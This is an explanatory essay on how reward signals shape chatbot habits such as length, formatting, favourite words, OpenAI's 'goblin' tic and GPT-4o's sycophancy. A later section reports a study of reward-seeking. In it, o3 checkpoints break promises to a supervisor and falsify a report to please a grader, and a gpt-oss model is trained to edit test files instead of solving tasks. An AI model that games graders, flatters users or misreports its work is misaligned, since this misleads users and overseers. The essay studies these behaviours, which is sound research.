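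Much of the evidence in SEAL supports this reading. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but only 34% of those both got wrong. Errors were also more common when the rejected response looked good, the chosen one looked bad, or the two were very similar. Such ambiguous pairs give the reward model little guidance about quality, so a small stylistic preference can decide which response scores higher.

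Revel and colleagues tested this by having a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. Agreement with the annotators fell by 3 percentage points. Among the attributes they checked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the chosen response lost its positive tone, the odds of a new error rose by about 13%.

### A feature with an odds ratio of 161

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for accidental correlations without starting from a list of attributes. A language model reads samples of the data and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The researchers run every program on the data, keep the patterns that are significantly associated with a label, and recheck them on held-out data.

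They measure the association as an odds ratio. Suppose 40 of 100 preferred responses and 5 of 100 rejected ones contain an apology. Among responses with an apology, the odds of being preferred are 40 to 5, or 8. Among responses without one, they are 60 to 95, or about 0.63. The odds ratio is 8/0.63, or about 12.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to each part of RewardBench 2. On the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and all the responses that contained one had the same label, presumably "preferred", since the benchmark tests whether reward models favour refusing harmful requests. The exact figure means little, because an odds ratio with no exceptions is infinite unless the researcher adjusts for the empty category, as Ravuru and Srivastava probably did. On the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of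 the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting, mostly in rejected responses. On the part about precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

These results describe labelled data. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run a reward model on RewardBench 2, so the results are not evidence that any reward model favours apologies. But they show that a reward model could score well on the safety part by rewarding "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", without recognising which requests are harmful.

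Their other experiments show that a model doesn't always learn a preference from a correlation in its training data. In film reviews, they found ten word patterns with an average odds ratio of about 5. They edited eight of these out of the text, and none of the eight had a significant effect on the predictions of BERT, an older language model trained to classify the reviews. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining, relied on only six, although both had learned the task from the same examples.

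### What the pretrained model contributes

Reward models can differ for the same reason. In the earlier search over one-word answers, a Gemma reward model ranked "love" first and a Llama reward model ranked "freedom" first, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) returned to the ten reward models from that search, each built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3, to test whether this difference was part of a pattern.

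Word lists from psychology cover two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Each reward model ranked these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

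The underlying language models had the same tendencies before anyone turned them into reward models. When Christian and colleagues asked them the same questions, Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also used the exponential formula for RLHF in reverse, taking the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities as the reward that would turn one into the other. Rare tokens can produce very large ratios, so they weighted each one by its average probability under the two models. For a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Gemma and Llama models they compared, which ranged from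 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Differences in how developers trained the ten reward models could still explain these results, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, Unified Feedback, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data shrank the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The amount of data mattered much more than the choice of dataset.

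Even that much data did not always close the gap. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did, and it still differed from Llama after 106,000 pairs. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

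In their controlled runs, Christian and colleagues measured the gap with one-word answers to a single question, and ordinary preference data contains very little about that question. The runs don't show that 100,000 pairs are necessary for attributes that the data covers well. Kumar and colleagues' experiment with prefixes is evidence against this, since training on Reddit data gave all their models the same preference. Christian and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation, and full training might have erased more of the gap. A pretrained model's influence is probably strongest on attributes in which the preference pairs rarely differ, and Movva and colleagues' method would find no feature for those attributes.

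### Telling the sources apart

Suppose a reward model favours lists, and in the preference pairs where only one response has a list, that response wins 80% of the time. The annotators might like lists and choose them 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. Or they might care only about correctness, and the response with the list is the correct one in 80% of these pairs. Either way, a reward model that can detect lists but not correctness learns the same bonus, log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points.

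Two experiments can distinguish these explanations. In the first, new annotators label the same pairs, judging only correctness. If the original annotators liked lists and lists had no relation to correctness, the list's win rate falls to 50%. If lists accompanied correct answers, it stays at 80%. In the second, the original annotators label a balanced set of pairs, in which the response with the list is correct half of the time. The list's win rate is then 80% if they like lists and 50% if they care only about correctness.

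A developer can then train a reward model on each set of labels and use counterfactual pairs to measure how strong each model's bias is. For a third comparison, the developer can train a different base model on the original data.

| Source of the preference | New annotators, same pairs | Same annotators, balanced pairs | Same data, different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators like the attribute | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |
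| It accompanies better answers | Remains | Shrinks | Remains |
| Pretrained model | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Changes |

Changing the training data can correct a reward model's preference without identifying its cause. When Movva and colleagues swapped labels, they taught the reward model to favour refusals, which would have weakened its dislike of refusals whatever had caused it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added an attribute only to rejected responses, which would likewise have weakened a preference for that attribute whatever its cause. Comparing the two reward models at OpenAI doesn't identify the cause either, because they differed in more than their annotators.

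Changing the base model can also give a misleading result. If both base models learned the same preference from similar web text, the preference will remain after the change and appear to come from the annotators' data. The base model can also affect which accidental correlations a model picks up, as with BERT and RoBERTa.

Each source of preference in the table has its own remedy. If annotators like an attribute that the developer doesn't want, the developer can change the instructions, recruit different people or subtract a penalty from the reward. More data from the same annotators would only reinforce the preference. If the attribute tends to appear in better answers, balanced pairs are enough, and Kumar and colleagues' random prefixes are a simple way to produce them. If the preference comes from pretraining, the developer can choose another base model or collect pairs that differ in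 the attribute, since ordinary pairs may rarely contain it.

A reward model's bias toward lists can have several sources at once. To separate them, a developer could train four reward models, one for each combination of two base models and two sets of labels for the same pairs, and measure each model's bias relative to the spread of its rewards. Suppose the bias is 1.0 with the first base model and the original labels, and 0.4 with the new labels, while the second base model gives 0.8 and 0.2. Changing the labels then lowers the bias by 0.6, and changing the base model lowers it by 0.2. The 0.2 left after both changes could come from lists accompanying correct answers or from a preference that both base models share, and training on balanced pairs would help show which.

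## Working back from a model's behaviour to the reward

When a developer already knows about a preference, training several reward models can separate its sources. But often the first sign of a problem is a habit in a released chatbot, and nobody knows which reward signal, if any, favoured it. The developer then has to work backwards from the change in the chatbot's behaviour.

### Reading the reward from the probabilities

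In theory, the policy itself reveals the reward. If training reached its optimum, solving the earlier formula for the optimal policy gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every response to prompt x. DPO relies on the same identity. In the paper that introduced it, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), β is the KL coefficient, so the formula there multiplies the logarithm by β.

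Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 2% to 6% and lowers that of another from 4% to 2%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.10 and −0.69, which differ by 1.79. At β = 1, the first response's reward must have been 1.79 points higher than the second's, and at β = 5, 0.36 points higher. A researcher who doesn't know β can still recover the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the differences between them.

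The same calculation works for an attribute's frequency, but the result is easy to misread as the attribute's average effect on reward. In the earlier example, responses with a joke scored lower on average than a response without one, yet training at β = 1 multiplied the odds of a joke by about 15, which the calculation converts to log(15), or 2.7 points in favour of jokes.

The identity also yields a reward for any two policies, even if no reinforcement learning took place between them. If a developer fine-tunes a model on examples full of exclamation marks, the identity assigns a positive reward to exclamation marks, although the training used no reward signal. It recovers an effective reward, which is the reward that would have produced the same change in a single, perfectly optimised stage of training.

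Real training departs from that ideal in the ways described earlier, and each departure distorts the effective reward. Rare habits grow more slowly than they would in the ideal case, so their effective reward comes out too low. If the developer combined several reward signals, the formula recovers only their joint effect. If a habit spread to prompts where it earned nothing, the formula gives a reward there too. If the policy never generated a response in training, any change in that response's probability is a side effect of training on other responses.

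### Reconstructing a reward from samples

People outside a company usually can't read the probabilities of the trained or base policy, but they may be able to collect responses. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the effective reward from responses alone. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained policy and four from the base policy, then train a separate network to pick out the trained policy's response. The network gives each response a score s and chooses response i with probability exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). It chooses as well as possible only when the scores equal the logarithm of π/π_base plus a constant. That sum is the reward multiplied by β.

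They tested this on policies trained from Llama 2 against five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards ranked responses much as the real ones did, with Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means identical order. They then trained new policies against the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 judged the new policies' answers about as good as the original policies' answers, preferring the new ones 46–49% of the time.

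The policy trained on the reconstructed reward wasn't necessarily like the original trained policy, though. In one comparison, the KL divergence from the original was 0.046 for the base policy and 0.024 for the new one, so training on the reconstructed reward had closed only about half of the gap. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), which applied a related method to RLHF-trained models, reports the same problem. Beigi and colleagues also need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking to find the parts of a reconstructed reward that reflect it, so somebody must already have noticed the hacking.

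### Looking for the reward inside the policy

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of the reward in the trained policy's activations. They used PPO to train three small language models (70 to 160 million parameters) to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They knew the reward exactly, because it was the sum of human sentiment ratings for each word, divided by five and limited to between −10 and 10.

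The researchers picked the five layers that had changed most in training and used sparse autoencoders to simplify their activations. They wrote sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The further the activations for "great" lay from those for "okay", the higher the reward they assumed the model had learned for "great". They gave the distance between "awful" and "okay" a negative sign. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, to predict these values, and compared its predictions with the human ratings.

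The probe recovered almost none of the words' order by rating. Kendall's τ between predicted and true ratings was 0.042, 0.093 and 0.023 for the three models, and only the 0.093 was statistically significant. For one model, the probe predicted −0.81 for "precious", which had a true rating of 2.7. The probe was better at predicting the sign, which it got right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. Its predictions were also more accurate for words that the trained policy wrote often.

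On a simpler task, classifying text as rewarded or penalised, the probes were at least 99.8% accurate. But Marks and colleagues chose the labels, and swapped them between two sets of models because training had rewarded helpful and harmless answers in one set and toxic answers in the other. A probe that only detects toxicity would succeed in both cases, and a language model can represent toxicity before any reinforcement learning. Their baseline for the word ratings, a probe with random weights, doesn't address this problem. Applying the same probe to the models before reinforcement learning would have shown how much the reward had added.

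They also removed features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. The average reward of the continuations fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for one policy and from 1.95 to 1.69 for another, and stayed at 1.43 for the third. So some of these features affected what the policies wrote, but the result falls far short of recovering an unknown reward from a large chatbot.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A developer that has kept the rollouts and their scores doesn't have to reconstruct the reward. OpenAI's investigation of goblin metaphors, which it described in April 2026, is the most detailed public example of using these records.

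In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before, and it didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time. Even a weak preference could have caused it. Under the log-ratio identity, making a rare word 2.75 times as common requires an effective advantage of log(2.75)/β, or about 1 point at β = 1.

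The habit became easy to notice with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, an online post from before OpenAI's explanation, a user reported three goblins in four messages, including the phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI then compared ChatGPT's optional personalities, each of which adds its own instructions to the prompt. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

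The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, which could explain some of the goblins even if no reward favoured them. People who choose that personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. But neither explains why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. According to an OpenAI chart, they rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

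OpenAI therefore suspected the training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

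This explained the goblins under the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI had applied that reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions. To find out whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without those instructions. The frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

OpenAI also describes how the habit can pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a word that reinforcement learning has made more common also appears more often in the examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

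If each round of training and reuse multiplied the share of responses containing a word by 2.75, that share would rise from 0.01% to 0.21% after three rounds. Fine-tuning can also preserve the habit after the reward is removed, because the next model is trained on examples that already contain it.

### How strong the evidence is

The best part of the investigation compares rollouts from the training itself, measuring the reward gap between responses to the same task.

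The 76.2% is the share of datasets with a positive result, not the share of comparisons in which a response with a goblin beat one without. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the advantage in any of them. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with a positive result in 16. If the words made no difference and each dataset had an even chance of a positive result, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI picked this signal because it stood out from others, and if there were 20 such signals, there would be a 24% chance that at least one did this well by luck. But this was also the signal for the personality where the goblins were concentrated, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

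The comparison can't show whether the reward responded to the creature words themselves, because the signal was supposed to favour playful writing and responses with goblins were probably more playful than the rest. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in a few hundred rollouts and rescoring them. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the signal was a learned reward model, an LLM judge with a rubric or something else. That affects the remedy, because a developer can rewrite a rubric but has to retrain a reward model or adjust its score.

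The evidence that the habit spread to other prompts is suggestive. For a rare word, an equal proportional rise means an equal rise in log-odds, which is what would happen if training had made the word more likely everywhere. But another reward signal that applied to all prompts could have produced the same pattern. The rise was also unequal in the chart of released models, where mentions increased about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality and only 1.6-fold under the default. Later training may have suppressed the habit outside the Nerdy personality, or real users' prompts may differ from those in training. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

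OpenAI could run the missing experiment by training two copies of the policy from the same checkpoint on the same prompts, with the Nerdy reward removed for one. If mentions of goblins no longer increased in that copy, either with or without the Nerdy instructions, the reward would be the cause in both cases. If they still increased without the instructions, something else would be contributing.

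Removing the reward would also remove the incentive to be playful, so a third copy would help. A program would replace each creature word in its responses with a neutral one before the reward signal scored them. This copy would still earn points for playfulness, but not for creature words. If goblins became more common anyway, they would be a by-product of the playful style.

OpenAI's own fixes can't substitute for this experiment. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but this only removed the prompt that most often produced them. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. If a later model mentions goblins less, either or both of these changes could be the cause.

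GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so retiring the personality didn't remove the habit. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and doesn't say whether that training still used the Nerdy reward. The habit may have come from the reward, the fine-tuning examples or both. If it came from the examples, it would already be present before reinforcement learning, and comparing GPT-5.5 before and after that stage would miss most of it.

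As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that it forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. An outsider who then counted mentions of goblins in Codex's output would have measured the effect of the instruction as well as the model's own behaviour. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, so users can compare the output with and without it.

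Engadget also reports that OpenAI found a single reward mechanism responsible for the Nerdy personality's creature language. OpenAI itself makes the slightly weaker claim that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour and that one of them came from this training. The rollout comparison supports that claim well, but doesn't show how much of the increase this incentive caused.

### A procedure for other habits

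A developer can use the same approach for any habit that a program or a judge can detect reliably:

1. Measure how often the habit occurs in successive models and checkpoints, using a fixed set of prompts. Production traffic can mislead, because users and their questions change.
2. Compare its frequency per response across system prompts, topics and languages, to find where it is concentrated.
3. Collect rollouts from the training run in which it grew. For each prompt with rollouts of both kinds, subtract the average reward without the habit from the average with it. Do this for every reward signal and for the combined score that training used.
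4. Select the suspicious signals on half of the prompts, then test them on the other half.
5. Edit the habit out of some rollouts, or into others, and score them again to find out whether the signal responds to the habit or to something that accompanies it.
6. Search the fine-tuning examples and preference pairs for the habit, and track it on prompts where the suspicious signal doesn't apply.
7. Train again with the signal removed or corrected, and more than once if possible, because two identical runs can also differ by chance.

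Rare habits take a lot of data to study. If a word occurs in 0.1% of rollouts and the developer generates eight rollouts per prompt, they need about 50,000 prompts to find 400 that have rollouts both with and without the word.

The rollouts should also come from the same checkpoint. Suppose the word has no effect on the reward, but appears in 1% of early rollouts, which average 1 point, and in 10% of late rollouts, which average 2 because the policy has improved. If the developer pools equal numbers of early and late rollouts, those with the word average 1.91 points and those without it 1.48, because a larger share of the rollouts with the word are late ones.

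Length can also mislead, because a longer answer has more chances to mention a goblin. The developer can compare answers of similar length, or repeat the analysis with control words such as "wizard" that are about as rare and as playful. If answers with the control words score just as well, the reward signal probably favours the playful style rather than goblins in particular.

It also helps to check whether the measured gap is large enough to explain the habit. If rewards are roughly constant within each group, a gap of 0.2 points at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the habit by at most 1.22, which could account for a 20% rise but not a 40-fold one. A much larger rise would suggest that the gap grew during training, that a few responses scored exceptionally well, or that the fine-tuning data contributed.

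### The GPT-4o rollback

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to explain a more serious habit with much less evidence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

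OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May, it explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

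The main claim is that each change looked beneficial alone but the combination was harmful. This is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose sycophantic responses score 0.3 points less than others under the old mix of rewards. Adding the thumbs signal raises their score by 0.2, and a change in the data also raises it by 0.2. With either change alone, they still score 0.1 points less than others and sycophancy declines, but with both changes they score 0.1 points more and sycophancy spreads.

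OpenAI doesn't give any such measurements. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says that the changes "may have played a part". Unlike the goblin report, this account doesn't compare sycophantic rollouts with others for the same prompt, and it doesn't show how much the thumbs signal favoured agreement. The rollback doesn't identify the cause either, because it reversed every change at once. To find the cause, OpenAI could have trained a model with each combination of the suspected changes, which would take eight runs for three changes.

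The tests before release had missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users tend to approve of flattery, flattery improves both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch.

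OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a text search, but detecting sycophancy requires someone to judge whether the model should have agreed. For habits like sycophancy, the third step of the procedure needs a judge who doesn't share the bias being investigated.

### When the policy follows the grader

These investigations assume that training gives a policy fixed habits, such as mentioning goblins or agreeing with users. A policy could also learn to adapt to whatever it believes the grader will score highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

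On the training prompts, a reward-seeking policy may behave exactly like one that tries to do what its developer intends, because the grader usually rewards what the developer intended. The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model different beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other, the documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

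The documents must give the grader and the users opposing preferences. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. A model that switched to list comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

The measure is the difference between the two copies' log-odds of using list comprehensions. If 70% of the first copy's programs use them and 30% of the second copy's do, the difference is 0.85 − (−0.85), or 1.7, in the grader's favour. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned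 slightly towards the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how strongly the checkpoints sided with one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

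A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

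| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents. So the documents about a grader that rewards task completion barely changed its behaviour, while those about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. The results were similar in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

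Training that rewards cheating had a related effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to edit the test files instead of solving the coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the use of list comprehensions differed in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for this version. The same kind of training raised the difference from 2 to 15 points for another model, Kimi K2.5.

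The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and the rise was weaker or uncertain on some of the coding tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they may behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released. Fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare the models on unrelated prompts before and after the fine-tuning.

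Still, the two copies of the late checkpoint had identical reward histories, and one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. A list of fixed preferences, such as "completes the task even if it has to break a promise", would describe only the copy that broke its promise more often. A researcher could test the goblin habit in the same way, by giving one copy of a model documents in which graders like creature metaphors and users dislike them, and giving another copy documents in which these preferences are reversed. If both copies mentioned goblins equally often, the habit probably wouldn't depend on what the model believes about its grader.

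## How far rewards explain length, formatting and word choice

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had kept the rollouts and their scores. For most other habits, such as long answers or the word "delve", outside researchers have only open models and small experiments to work with. Their evidence that a reward caused a habit comes in three grades:

- Preference: a reward signal scores responses higher when they have the habit.
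- Growth: the habit is more common after training than before it.
- Intervention: changing the reward, and nothing else, changes how common the habit becomes.

A reward may favor a habit without affecting the policy, either because the policy never writes that way or because another reward signal cancels the effect. A habit may also become more common because of some other part of training. Intervening on the reward can show whether it caused the increase, but only for the training run in which researchers tried it. In the goblin investigation, OpenAI showed the preference and the increase but not that one caused the other, since it didn't report a run with the suspected reward removed.

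### Length

The best and oldest evidence on length comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with artificially generated better and worse replies). The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

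*A Long Way to Go* measured how much of the reward gain from training came from length by sorting responses into groups 20 tokens wide and checking how far the average reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length, so about 98% of the gain came from the shift to longer responses. The share was 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is the least certain, because few responses after training were as short as the earlier ones, which left little to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 85%. All these shares also include the effect of anything that usually accompanies length, such as extra facts.

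They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

The reward is highest when the response has exactly L tokens, and L was somewhat above the starting policy's average. The table shows the average length in tokens of each method's responses, and how often a panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred them to the starting policy's.

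| Dataset | Trained on reward model | Trained on length only | Longest of 8 responses, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58%, 230 tokens | 56%, 118 tokens | 48%, 141 tokens |
| Stack | 58%, 257 tokens | 59%, 252 tokens | 57%, 249 tokens |
| RLCD | 63%, 94 tokens | 64%, 98 tokens | 52%, 117 tokens |

The length formula did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. The judges may favour long responses, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses gave longer text than training on length did, and the judges liked it less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its responses with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to gain length. Without the penalty, the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

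The researchers also changed the reward model's training data, removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, a policy trained against the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and the judges preferred it to the policy trained against the original reward model 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same change shortened responses only from 94 to 82 tokens, because the new reward model still favoured length nearly as much as the old one. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened the RLCD responses to 72 tokens, but on Stack and WebGPT the policy's reward did not improve.

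So a reward could cause long answers in 2023, but not all current reward models favour long answers. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often scored a long correct solution below a short wrong one. Some recent language models' responses still get longer during training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that an OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote substantially longer responses after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. The increase therefore didn't come from the supervised examples, but the comparison doesn't show whether the preference pairs favoured length itself or something that came with it.

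### Bold text, lists and emoji

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of formatting at every step from the preference data to the trained policy. In the first test, seven scorers compared 200 responses with each kind of formatting against the same responses with that formatting removed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer favoured the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

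| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 |
| Zephyr (implicit DPO reward) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 |

Six of the seven reward models favoured bold text, and five favoured lists. They disagreed sharply on emoji, so a developer's choice of reward model could make emoji more or less common. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. That training weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists. Even a win rate of 98% may reflect only a tiny bonus in reward.

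The researchers next created the bias on purpose. They removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and then added a few pairs in which the formatted response won. Without these pairs, the reward model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. When they made up 0.7% of the dataset, at most about 500 pairs, it did so 88% of the time. For lists, the same proportion raised the rate from 51% to 77.5%. So few pairs may have been enough because the cleaned dataset contained no examples in which a formatted response lost. Ordinary data contains some, so the same 500 pairs would probably have less effect there.

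Finally, they trained copies of one Llama 3 model by DPO against four reward models: the one without added pairs, one biased towards bold text, one biased towards lists and one biased towards both. Each reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the policy was trained on the best and the worst. All four policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model, which already used both often. The policy trained against the reward model biased towards bold text used more bold than the policy trained against the one without added pairs. The policies had the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, so this is intervention evidence.

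With another starting model that used less formatting, PPO and an iterative form of DPO, which repeatedly collects new responses, amplified the bias more than ordinary DPO did. After one round with 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO did with 60,000. Later rounds increased the bias further because the reward model was then ranking responses from a policy that used more formatting.

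These experiments show that a small bias in preference data can affect a policy's formatting, but not that this happened in any particular chatbot. Zhang and colleagues didn't train policies with a bias towards emoji, so their evidence on emoji covers only preferences. The nearest thing to a formatting intervention on a large released model is Reflection's report that data filters and reward changes suppressed unnecessary Markdown in Beam, but the report doesn't separate the effects of the two.

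### Favourite words

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the Base version of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which had only been pretrained, with the Instruct version, which had also been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They gave each model the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had it continue them. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 per million, which is only one or two occurrences, to 51.4. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had named as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in Instruct's text.

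This is growth evidence, but the comparison covers all the training between Base and Instruct. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning promotes such words. However, a model would also learn "underscore" from supervised examples that used it often, and the supervised stage included many examples.

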